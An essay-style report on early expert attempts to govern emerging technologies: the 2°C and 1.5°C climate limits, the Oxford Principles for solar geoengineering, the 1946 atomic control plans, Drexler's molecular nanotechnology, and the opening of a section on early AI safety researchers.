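Critics call the two-degree limit arbitrary, and its defenders mostly agree. Richard Betts, a scientist at Britain's Met Office, compared it to a speed limit. The danger at any speed depends on the road, the car and the driver, but a separate limit for each case would be unworkable, so the authorities pick a simple number that balances the advantages and risks. The comparison is a good explanation of why the limit is not 1.9°C or 2.1°C, but it works less well for the choice between 1.5°C and 2°C, because the people who bear most of the extra danger are often not the ones who benefit from the higher limit.

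The Copenhagen wording is harder to defend because it calls the limit a scientific view. Scientists can estimate how much reef or coastline the world would lose at 2°C, but whether that loss is acceptable is a value judgement. Jaeger and Jaeger reply that a word like "dangerous" always mixes facts with values, so any limit will need both. Their argument justifies having a limit, but not calling it scientific. The wording let ministers adopt the limit without defending the judgement behind it, while scientists could say the choice was political.

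No government has to answer for the result either, so if the world passes 2°C, each can blame the rest. The 1988 Toronto conference had proposed a different kind of target, a 20% cut in industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, which specified who should do what and when. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 followed that model and did not mention 2°C, but the United States stayed out. Cointe and colleagues observe that before Copenhagen, negotiators discussed several linked targets and could agree only on 2°C, the vaguest and least directly binding. Governments may have accepted the limit partly because it committed none of them to anything in particular. If so, a stricter version might have had fewer supporters.

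Another worry is that people will give up once the world passes the limit, or will rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air later. Jaeger and Jaeger argued in 2010 that passing 2°C for a time would not invalidate the limit, any more than speeding invalidates a speed limit, and they cited an estimate that removal would cost at most €40 a tonne. On UNEP's path, warming would peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. If removal reverses warming about as readily as emissions cause it, that return would require removing roughly 400 to 600 billion tonnes, which would cost €16 trillion to €24 trillion even at that price. Cutting methane emissions could provide some of the cooling.

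The comparison with speeding also fails here, because speeding has no lasting effect once the driver slows down, whereas lost species and melted ice sheets do not come back when the temperature falls. Free Press Journal's *World set to breach 1.5C warming limit but route back remains open* reports that UNEP considers carbon removal credible only if the peak stays well below 2°C, and only in addition to cutting emissions.

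In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), the research group Climate Analytics criticized UNEP's September report on overshoot for saying little about phasing out fossil fuels. In PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says*, UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, insists that 1.5°C is still the goal, and the climate scientist Andrew Weaver says that every tenth of a degree avoided means less damage. Weaver is right about the damage, but governments have little reason to hurry if they can miss a goal without having to abandon it.

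### How small island states got 1.5°C

2°C was never a plausible safe limit for low-lying islands. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports that the 5 to 10 centimetres of sea-level rise expected by 2050 could double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific. At Copenhagen, the island states asked for a limit of 1.5°C. They did not get it, but the accord provided for an assessment by 2015 that would consider it, and governments formalized the review at Cancún.

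The review gave the islands a scheduled chance to be heard. Scientists and delegates met in a series of expert sessions from 2013 to 2015, and the resulting report rejected the idea that warming up to 2°C was safe. In Paris, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, assembled a coalition of rich and poor countries that supported a 1.5°C limit. Countries that preferred the 2°C limit could accept the new wording because it kept that limit and added 1.5°C as a goal to pursue.

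Jaeger and Jaeger had thought 2°C was a much better focal point than 1.5°C, and expected governments to reconsider it only after decades of experience with cutting emissions. The change took five years and had little to do with such experience. The islands could change the limit because its scientific basis had always been loose and because they had secured a review. But the world had already warmed by about 1°C in 2015, so governments had adopted a goal they were likely to miss within about fifteen years.

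### The limit in late 2026

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025, rising by 0.27°C per decade. That rate is nearly three times the maximum the AGGG proposed. If it continues, warming would reach 1.5°C around 2030 and 2°C in the late 2040s.

El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, pushes some years above the long-term trend. Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, expects warming of about 1.52°C in 2026 and 1.7°C in 2027. These years alone would not breach the Paris limits, which refer to averages over decades. But in 2026 UNEP for the first time called staying below 1.5°C impossible, having previously called it unlikely, according to Eos' *The world will overshoot 1.5C and must now remove carbon*. UNEP projects 2.8°C by 2100 on current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, according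 to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

The decision from the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil was the first to acknowledge that the world would probably overshoot 1.5°C, according to the trade publication OGN. The RELX SDG Resource Centre's *COP30’s Global ‘Collective Effort’* notes that the decision also reaffirmed both temperature goals and resolved to limit the size and length of any overshoot.

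The next conference, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without agreement on its main text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for an advocacy network, blames the EU and says that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. A shared temperature limit could not settle the disputes over fossil fuels and finance, because it does not specify which fuels to give up or who should pay. Delegates also failed to agree on guidance for national targets and postponed it to the next session.

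## Principles for solar geoengineering written before any deployment

Slow progress on cutting emissions led some scientists to reconsider cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, an idea Roger Revelle's panel had raised in 1965. In December 2009, when most geoengineering methods had yet to be developed, five academics in Britain proposed the Oxford Principles for governing them. A committee of MPs endorsed the principles just over three months later. Nearly every expert report on the subject has since repeated them, but no agency or court enforces them, so they are a good test of what early principles can achieve on their own.

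### How particles would cool the Earth

Large volcanic eruptions throw sulphur compounds into the stratosphere, where they form fine droplets that reflect sunlight. The world cooled temporarily after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, and aircraft could deliberately produce the same effect. Particles would have to reflect about 1.7% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs to balance a doubling of carbon dioxide.

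Average temperatures could start to fall within months of deployment, according to Lazard (2026) in *Planetary Power*, a collection of articles on the politics of geoengineering. The cooling would be uneven, and rainfall would change too. Climate models give conflicting results on whether some regions would become wetter or drier. The carbon dioxide would also stay in the air and continue to acidify the oceans.

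The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so a programme would have to keep replacing them. If it had been offsetting 1°C of warming and then stopped, most of that warming might return within about ten years, nearly four times as fast as the world is warming now.

### Why experts discussed governance so early

For years most climate scientists avoided discussing solar geoengineering because they feared that talk of a technical fix would weaken the case for cutting emissions. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen challenged this taboo in a 2006 editorial that called for research. In 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, concluded that social, legal and political issues would matter as much as technical ones in deciding whether geoengineering was acceptable.

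Stratospheric particles worried people in large part because they seemed cheap. Cutting emissions requires most big economies to cooperate, but a single government, or perhaps a very rich person, might be able to cool the planet without asking anybody. UK Parliament's *MPs call for early action on geoengineering regulation* (2010) gives this as one of three reasons to regulate early, along with the fact that small tests had already begun and the possibility that emissions cuts might fail. The danger of a lone actor may be smaller than people thought then. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

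### The five Oxford Principles

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee invited submissions on how to regulate geoengineering, and Rayner, Redgwell and colleagues (2009), in *Memorandum on draft principles for the conduct of geoengineering research*, replied with five pages. Steve Rayner studied the relationship between science and society, and Catherine Redgwell was an international lawyer. Both had served on the Royal Society's working group. The others were an ethicist, a psychologist who studied risk, and Tim Kruger, who worked on a way to make the ocean absorb more carbon dioxide. They proposed five principles, which also cover techniques for removing carbon dioxide from the air:

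1. Geoengineering to be regulated as a public good. Companies may help to deliver a technique, but public authorities should regulate it in the public interest.
2. Public participation in decisions. Researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects, and ideally get their consent beforehand. For particles in the stratosphere, the authors thought this would probably require global agreement.
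3. Disclosure of research and open publication of results. Researchers should reveal their plans and publish everything they find, including negative results.
4. Independent assessment of impacts. A body separate from the researchers should assess the environmental and social effects, including the risk of becoming locked into one technology or creating vested interests.
5. Governance before deployment. Nobody should decide to deploy a technique until robust governance exists.

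*The Oxford Principles* (Rayner, Heyward and colleagues, 2013) later explained that the principles were based on two main assumptions, that at least some research should take place and that somebody should govern it. The memorandum argued that refusing to study geoengineering would not make its use less likely, but would leave governments to choose a technique without enough evidence. This framing turned the debate to how scientists should do the research, and people who opposed all research had no principle to appeal to.

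### What the endorsements amounted to

In *The Regulation of Geoengineering* (March 2010), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee endorsed the five principles as a guide to research but asked for changes. The MPs wanted a definition of "public good", and they wanted any limits on patents to be written so that they did not deter investors. They also asked whether people affected by a test could veto it. They opposed even a short ban on testing, partly because scientists might continue in secret.

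The UK Government replied that September. Its *Government Response to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010) welcomes the principles as an outline whose details needed more discussion, and "broadly agrees" with the fifth. The MPs had wanted disclosure without exceptions, but ministers allowed some for commercial rights, security and personal confidentiality. The ministers also thought it too early for comprehensive regulation. The University of Oxford's *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles*, a case study written to show the impact of the university's research, claims that the government accepted the principles as policy, but the government's text does not go that far.

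Also in March 2010, scientists held a conference on climate engineering at Asilomar, modelled on the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. *The Asilomar International Conference on Climate Intervention Technologies* (Leinen, 2011), written by the head of the non-profit that sponsored the conference, reports more than 175 participants from fifteen countries, with Paul Berg as honorary chair. *The Economist* reported that the conference "generally endorsed" the Oxford Principles. The organisers then used them to write five similar principles, adding that governments should settle who would pay for any damage.

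The NIH had adopted the 1975 statement at once, but in 2010 no agency was ready to do the same for the geoengineering principles. Leinen left it to funders and governments to decide whether they could accept them.

Later that year, the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a text that many people call a moratorium on geoengineering. *Solar radiation management* (Jinnah and Dove, 2025), a history of the field's governance, points out that the text only "invites" countries to hold back until adequate controls exist. It does not cover small experiments that leave biodiversity unharmed, and the United States has never joined the convention.

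### The balloon that never flew

British research councils were already funding SPICE, a project that planned to test a way of delivering particles. The team wanted to test the equipment by pumping a little water up a hose to a tethered balloon. The councils withheld funding for this outdoor test until an independent panel could advise them on five criteria, including safety, public communication and engagement with interested groups. In 2012 the project's leader cancelled the test. People still dispute the reasons, but these included a patent application involving a team member and broader concerns about governance.

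SPICE is the best example of early governance restraining an experiment, since the water posed little danger. It is weaker evidence that the Oxford Principles had influence. According to Jinnah and Dove, the panel's criteria came from a separate framework for "responsible innovation" that social scientists were developing at the time. The principles did not forbid patents either. In a second memorandum, in 2010, the group that wrote them had asked only for a presumption against exclusive private control.

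The journal *Nature* complained in 2012 that the principles did not specify what researchers should do. Rayner and colleagues replied that the Belmont Principles, which guide American medical research on human subjects, are just as abstract and still influence the boards that approve such research. But those boards can block a study before it starts, and geoengineering had no equivalent except where a funder or university chose to set one up.

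### The Berlin Declaration

In August 2014 the Oxford group tried to add a review procedure for outdoor experiments. At a conference of more than 350 people in Berlin, its members presented a draft declaration that nobody should approve such experiments until there was a transparent review process with prior disclosure, independent evaluation and public participation. They hoped attendees would revise the text over four days and then sign it.

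Most participants had not expected a declaration. Parker, Morton and Collins, who arranged a public meeting to deal with the complaints, explain in *Reflecting on the "Berlin Declaration"* (2015) that the only way to change the text was to email one of the drafters. The drafters had asked anyone who disagreed with the whole exercise not to take part. Some scientists worried that the text would burden harmless experiments. Clive Hamilton, an Australian academic, called it an "insiders' charter" and offered a rival statement proposing an international body to oversee research. In a straw poll, most people opposed issuing any statement, and neither text got any signatures.

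Parker and colleagues found it ironic that the drafters wanted researchers to win public consent but had not won the consent of their own colleagues. They thought nearly everyone there agreed on transparency and some public engagement. If so, the objections were largely about who had the right to write the rules. An expert group that met in the United States reached a similar view in 2018, declaring that the time for reports by self-appointed experts, including its own report, was over.

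### Two American experiments

Harvard scientists planned an experiment called SCoPEx to release a small quantity of particles in the stratosphere and measure how they behaved. The university appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019. In March 2024 Harvard ended the project before any release, citing public engagement and technical problems. The committee concluded that governing one experiment at a time is extremely difficult, and that rules should exist long before researchers finalise their plans, whereas the fifth Oxford Principle requires governance only before deployment.

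The next month, a team led by the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. City staff had given permission, but the organisers, unlike Harvard's, had not told the public, because they feared that critics would try to stop them. The city council voted to end the experiment. Secrecy had allowed it to start, which Harvard's never did, but had also made residents angrier. Researchers who wanted to experiment outdoors had little reason to think that following the principles would get them permission.

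### Companies

Make Sunsets, a small American company, launches balloons carrying sulphur dioxide and sells "Cooling Credits" to pay for them. Its releases in Mexico led the government there to announce in January 2023 that it would prohibit large-scale solar geoengineering, partly because nobody had consulted it. The company continued elsewhere. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December that the company had enough cash for another thirteen months, so it may have to stop for lack of customers before it is held to any principles.

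Stardust, a company three Israeli physicists founded in 2023, is a more serious test of the principles. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) describes its plan to develop proprietary particles and systems to spread them from aircraft and monitor them. The company says it is doing research and has no plans to deploy the particles itself. It wants governments as customers and has hired a Washington lobbying firm.

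Stardust hired Janos Pasztor, a former UN official, to advise it on governance. His 2024 report recommended that the company be as transparent as possible, have outsiders check its science, and consider making its intellectual property freely available. These recommendations closely resemble the Oxford Principles. Stardust welcomed the recommendations, but by early 2025 it had not said that it would give up its intellectual property. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026), a December article co-written by Stardust's co-founder Amyad Spector, argues that engineered particles could help to build the measuring tools that any decision would need. That may be true, but it also gives governments a reason to buy Stardust's product before they have decided whether to cool the planet.

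### Whether to allow the research at all

Supporters of regulated research still accept the two assumptions of 2009. The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), an American non-profit, argues that prohibition may push research into the private sector and prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. In 2024, scientific and ethical advisers to the European Commission took a middle position, recommending a European moratorium on deployment with regular reviews and an exemption for responsible outdoor research.

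In 2022 a group of mostly European scholars proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Under it, governments would not fund the technology, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy it, or support it in international bodies, including through assessments by the IPCC. More than 500 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal, and African environment ministers called for such an agreement in 2023. Critics particularly disliked the limit on assessment because it would leave governments knowing less about a technique that another country might use.

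The newest case for non-use is a legal one, made in a November 2026 study led by the lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and summarised in University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). The study argues that precaution under international law normally restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. It adds that only full-scale use could show what reflecting sunlight does to the climate, and by then people would already be living with the results. It therefore concludes that states should not develop the technology. It also denies that taking part in research governance can replace the power to decide, which is a fair criticism of the second Oxford Principle.

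The argument is strong for questions that no small test can settle, such as how deployment would affect monsoon rainfall. It is weaker as a case against all outdoor experiments, because a small release might show that a particle clumps together or damages ozone, which would be a reason to abandon it.

In the United States, Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned releases intended to change the weather or the intensity of sunlight. Much of the support for these bans comes from people who believe that aircraft are already spraying the public with chemicals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) counts 70 such bills in 29 states during the latest legislative session, only one of which passed. Hiar (2026) reports in *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* that a conservative group is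 preparing to sue the companies.

The Kenai Peninsula Borough in Alaska, which has fewer than 60,000 people, passed a short permitting law in October 2026 after a cloud-seeding company surprised residents with tests. Anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate there must disclose the plan and get permission, or pay a fine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) calls this a world first. The law gives officials the power to enforce these requirements, which the Oxford Principles never gave anyone.

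### Who wrote the principles and who would live with the results

The five people who wrote the Oxford Principles all worked in Britain. Jinnah and Dove find that a few rich countries have driven most of the field's governance. Poorer countries may have more at stake, because they are often more vulnerable to climate change and to shifts in rainfall. In 2018 the ethicists Stephen Gardiner and Augustin Fragnière published the Tollgate Principles, partly because they thought the Oxford Principles contained too little about justice.

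Rayner and colleagues accepted that "public good" could mean either that nobody ends up worse off or that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never pay. If cooling saved one country's harvest and caused a drought in another, the first reading would forbid it and the second might allow it.

Governments have not settled such questions. Switzerland and several other countries proposed resolutions on geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and 2024 and withdrew both. In 2024 the African Group called the risks severe and perhaps existential, but also proposed a scientific group with balanced regional membership. The Degrees Initiative, which grew out of a project the Royal Society helped to start in 2010, has funded more than 170 researchers in 22 developing countries. This funding may do more for participation than the second principle did, because people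 can better question foreign studies if their country has its own scientists.

The imbalance was still visible in October 2026, when more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for three days. Renaissance Philanthropy, one of the funders that refuse to support mirror organisms, organised the meeting. DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, written by two participants, reports that people from the Global South made up a small share of attendees and that some actors were pressing for faster work with fewer constraints. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is becoming more public but remains divided over money, governance and deployment.

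### Public money and private money

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is now spending £56.8 million on climate cooling, including a limited number of small outdoor experiments. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) explains that the programme also pays for governance research. In one project, 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other actors in three two-day crisis simulations, none of which produced an agreement. Players used the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect their own countries' experiments. This is a serious problem for a principle that demands governance before deployment, because a government or company can call even a large release a test.

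The record differs for each principle, and between researchers who depend on public money or universities and companies that do not.

| Principle | Researchers with public or university support | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | SPICE had to satisfy a public panel, but no rule barred patents | Stardust keeps its particles proprietary |
| Public participation | A condition of SPICE's funding; the Alameda team left it until after the start | Make Sunsets did not consult Mexico |
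| Disclosure | Many funders already required open results | No general duty to disclose; Kenai now requires it locally |
| Independent assessment | Research councils and Harvard appointed outside panels | Stardust chose and hired its own adviser |
| Governance before deployment | No project got that far | Three state bans and a local permit law, none derived from the principles |

The Oxford Principles were not binding. Researchers who accepted limits did so because a funder, a university or a city council could stop them. The ideas may also have owed less to the Oxford group than the name suggests, since the Royal Society had already insisted that governance come before deployment. The group's main achievement was to put these ideas into five short phrases, which gave officials and scientists a shared vocabulary and probably made it easier for public funders to attach conditions to their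 grants.

Stardust's $75 million roughly equals ARIA's whole budget for climate cooling, and it came from investors who did not have to impose such conditions. But the company hopes to sell to governments, which could refuse to buy particles from anyone who keeps the research secret or the patents exclusive.

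## Two early expert plans that failed: atomic control in 1946 and molecular nanotechnology

The Oxford Principles at least gave officials a vocabulary, but other early experts failed to get any rule adopted, and histories of expert influence tend to leave them out. If twenty groups try to write rules for a new technology and four succeed, but historians write about only those four and two of the failures, readers will conclude that two thirds of such groups succeed, when the true rate is one in five.

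The failures that can be studied are also unusual, because a group that fails quietly leaves few sources. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, chose cases for a philanthropic foundation partly by how much they resembled AI risk research and partly by whether helpful sources existed. Because of this selection, two well-documented failures cannot correct the estimated success rate, but they can show what goes wrong when able people start early.

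### The Franck Report

In 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate controls. Churchill responded that Bohr was close to committing a crime (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory made a fuller case in June 1945, five weeks before the first test. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly through secrecy, because foreign physicists knew the basic facts. It also argued that the country could not buy up all the uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and probably had some. The scientists thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the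 American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Having more bombs would not make the country safe either, since a rival that feared being outgunned might strike first. Arms control theorists developed this argument fifteen years later. The committee calculated that ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles of cities and industry. Besides an agreement, the only protection it knew of was to scatter the population.

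The committee therefore wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb to foreign representatives, in a desert or on a barren island, before considering its use on Japan. Its members also argued that if no agreement was possible, the United States should extend its lead by keeping the bomb secret for longer, because the arms race would begin as soon as the world learned of it.

An international board could police an agreement by rationing uranium so strictly that no country could make bombs, though this would also rule out nuclear power. Or it could allow unlimited production and account for every pound of uranium. The government adopted neither approach and bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

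### An agency to own the dangerous work

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control of atomic energy, and the committee asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, the head of a government power company, chaired the group. The other members were three industrial executives and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Oppenheimer had to teach the others the physics, and he wrote much of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, as it came to be called.

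The consultants did not think inspection would be enough. If countries ran their own uranium mines and processing plants, inspectors would have to work out what each one was for. The plan instead gave a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, ownership of all uranium and of every activity that could lead to a weapon. Any national uranium mine would then break the rules, whatever its purpose, so finding one would give other countries early warning. Governments could still run power stations on fuel from the Authority.

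The Authority would do its own weapons research, because an agency that only enforced rules might not recognise a new danger. It would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country could gain a great advantage by seizing the plants on its territory.

The plan relied on a technical idea that turned out to be wrong. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding another isotope, so that it would still produce power but would not explode. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, criticised the idea soon after the plan became public.

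In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) deliberately left out how to get other nations to agree. Under their plan, the United States would reveal its secrets in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first stage might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. Neither group set a date for the United States to stop making bombs.

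### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 President Truman made Bernard Baruch, a financier, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch also got the power to rewrite the plan. The scientists disliked the appointment but had too little influence at the White House to stop it. Baruch presented the new version on 14 June, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal five days later.

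| | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns them | Private firms can run them | Countries keep them |
| Response to cheating | Early warning to other countries | Swift and certain punishment | Penalties under each country's own law |
| Security Council veto | Not a central issue | No veto over punishment | Veto stays |
| American bombs | Transfer in stages, with no date | Disposal once controls work | Destruction within three months |

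On 30 December the commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, so they went no further.

### Why the two governments refused

Baruch's terms gave Soviet leaders good reasons to refuse. The plan would have started with a survey of Soviet uranium while the United States kept making bombs, so the United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to asking a card player to show both his cards before the other side decided whether to keep playing. Ending the veto would also have achieved little, because countries could already go to war over a treaty violation without a vote. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes Oppenheimer as calling the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis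 for agreement".

Better terms would probably not have won Soviet agreement. In August 1945, seven months before the consultants finished, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 he approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposals. But Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, had suggested the change because the Americans were attacking the proposals for leaving inspection out. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

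American leaders did not want to give up the bomb either. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of an official history, they never considered concessions on the overall proposal, because they were relying on the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe while their own army went home. Many expected the monopoly to last far longer than the scientists had predicted. Secrecy made their judgement worse, and in January 1946 one group of military planners assumed the country had 196 bombs when it had about seven.

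Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the failure had more causes than it needed. The timing supports them, since Stalin had committed to building a bomb before Baruch was appointed. They also point out that any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union, a problem that came up again at Geneva in 1958. They think an agreement might have been possible only in very different circumstances, for example if Stalin had died in 1945. The scientists made mistakes, but a plan without the denaturing error would have met the same refusals.

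### What the scientists won

The scientists had more success at home. The army supported the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. About thirty scientists went to Washington in late 1945 to lobby for civilian control. According to the history blog Restricted Data, Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, asked the army to declassify it in January 1946 as part of the campaign for a rival bill. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act that August, which put a civilian commission in charge.

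This took effort away from the larger aim of international control. Barton Bernstein thinks the scientists worked much harder in 1946 on civilian control than on examining the international plans. The dispute also divided them, because Oppenheimer and other senior figures supported the army's bill. Issues in Science and Technology points out that the Act made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default, although many of the scientists had argued that secrecy could not work for long.

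Some of their technical analysis came back into use a decade later. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Summerscales describes it as a weaker version of the Authority, one that oversees nuclear material instead of owning it. By then uranium had turned out to be fairly common, so owning every mine no longer looked possible. The agency's methods resemble the Franck committee's bookkeeping, but counting uranium is an obvious way to keep track of it, so the idea may not have come from the committee. The 1946 plan is a more likely source of the principle of controlling materials instead of knowledge, which later non-proliferation schemes kept.

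Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay applying the case to AI, suggests that partial enforcement may be more feasible than a monopoly. For nuclear weapons, partial measures came late. The superpowers had fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Some countries that accepted help with peaceful nuclear programs, including India, later built bombs.

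### Drexler's assemblers

In 1986 Eric Drexler, an American engineer, published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book on molecular nanotechnology, and helped found the Foresight Institute in California to prepare for the technology. The book warned about "assemblers", tiny machines that nobody had built. They would hold reactive molecules in position and bond them to an object a few atoms at a time. Drexler thought they could build almost anything that the laws of nature allow.

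An assembler could build another assembler. If each took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one would become about 69 billion after 36 doublings, or ten hours. They would stop when they ran out of energy or material. People worried that somebody might design a version that could feed on ordinary living matter, a scenario known as "grey goo".

Drexler wanted people to build assemblers, and thought good design and early preparation could reduce the danger. After a workshop in 1999, the institute wrote safety guidelines for developers. The main rule was that no replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A designer could prevent this by making the replicator depend on a component that does not occur in nature, much as Roy Curtiss's weakened *E. coli* depended on a special acid.

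Such a rule guards against accidents but not against people who ignore it. *Differential Nanotechnology Development* quotes a warning from the Foresight-linked Institute for Molecular Manufacturing that terrorists might "with considerable difficulty" engineer replicators that spread in the wild. The institute wanted regulation and monitoring as well as professional ethics, but the guidelines never became law.

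### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. A chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, he wrote, and controlling them all would take many mechanical fingers. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

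Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that ribosomes follow genetic instructions to build proteins without needing to grip every atom. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. He also accused Drexler of frightening children.

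The ribosome is a good counterexample to the claim that no molecular machine can build things by following instructions, but it does not show that a machine could do the same with hard, dry materials, as most of Drexler's predictions required. Drexler had published calculations for such machines in a 1992 technical book, but he had no working device. Smalley had not shown that every possible design would fail.

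### How the programme took the name

The US government funded a different kind of nanotechnology. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and in December 2003, two days after the Smalley exchange appeared, President Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion over four years. The programme defined its subject mainly by size, so chemists and materials scientists could apply for money to do work they already knew how to do. Muehlhauser says the initiative largely excluded Drexler and sidelined his ideas in favour of more feasible research.

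Some of the original concern survived in the 2003 law, which asked the National Academies to study safety questions that included self-replicating machines but put no limits on building them. The academies reported in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what molecular manufacturing might achieve, and recommended experiments. Safety research under the programme was mostly about whether ordinary nanoparticles are toxic. Drexler had also changed his position. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators, and that deliberate misuse was the more serious danger.

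Muehlhauser suggests that the advocates made their own position worse by seeking popular attention before doing much technical work and by speaking dismissively of mainstream chemistry. Chemists resented the publicity and worked to keep the advocates out. He found the same pattern in cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, where professional societies changed their rules to bar its supporters.

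He is very uncertain whether this behaviour held either field back, and the comparison doesn't show whether it did. Most specialists also doubted claims on which both fields rested, which might explain the slow growth even if there had been no quarrels. A better test would be a field with equally tactless advocates whose technology soon worked. Thirty years after the book, in a conversation recorded in Open Philanthropy (2016), Drexler was still discussing possible first steps, such as a molecular 3D printer.

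### Two different obstacles

The atomic scientists got much further than Drexler. After Hiroshima, officials knew they needed advice, and few people outside the Manhattan Project could give it. The United States, then the world's strongest country, based its official policy on the scientists' plan, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union also had to agree. Nanotechnology officials had little reason to ask Drexler about replicators when a Nobel laureate in chemistry was telling them that such machines could not exist. Better scientific standing, which early AI safety researchers also lacked, might have won Drexler a hearing, but the atomic scientists' high standing did not change Stalin's mind.

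An arms race followed the failure of the 1946 plan for atomic control. The failure of the nanotechnology plan has done no visible harm, because nobody has built a self-replicating assembler. Officials may still have been wrong to ignore the warning, since someone may yet build one. But a binding rule in 2003 would have had no assemblers to regulate, and if it had defined the danger by technique, as the recombinant DNA rules did, it might mainly have hampered ordinary chemistry.

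## Early AI safety researchers compared with the earlier communities

The first AI safety researchers were in much the same position as Eric Drexler. According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), people at first regarded AI safety as science fiction or pseudoscience. Drexler never won over the chemists, but the AI safety researchers eventually persuaded some leading figures in AI. Some of the researchers also helped found the companies that now build the most advanced systems.

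### From one institute to a small field

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the institute's early work as technical research and building up the field. In 2003 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, introduced the best-known thought experiment, about a machine that makes paperclips. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed the name "AI safety engineering" in 2010.

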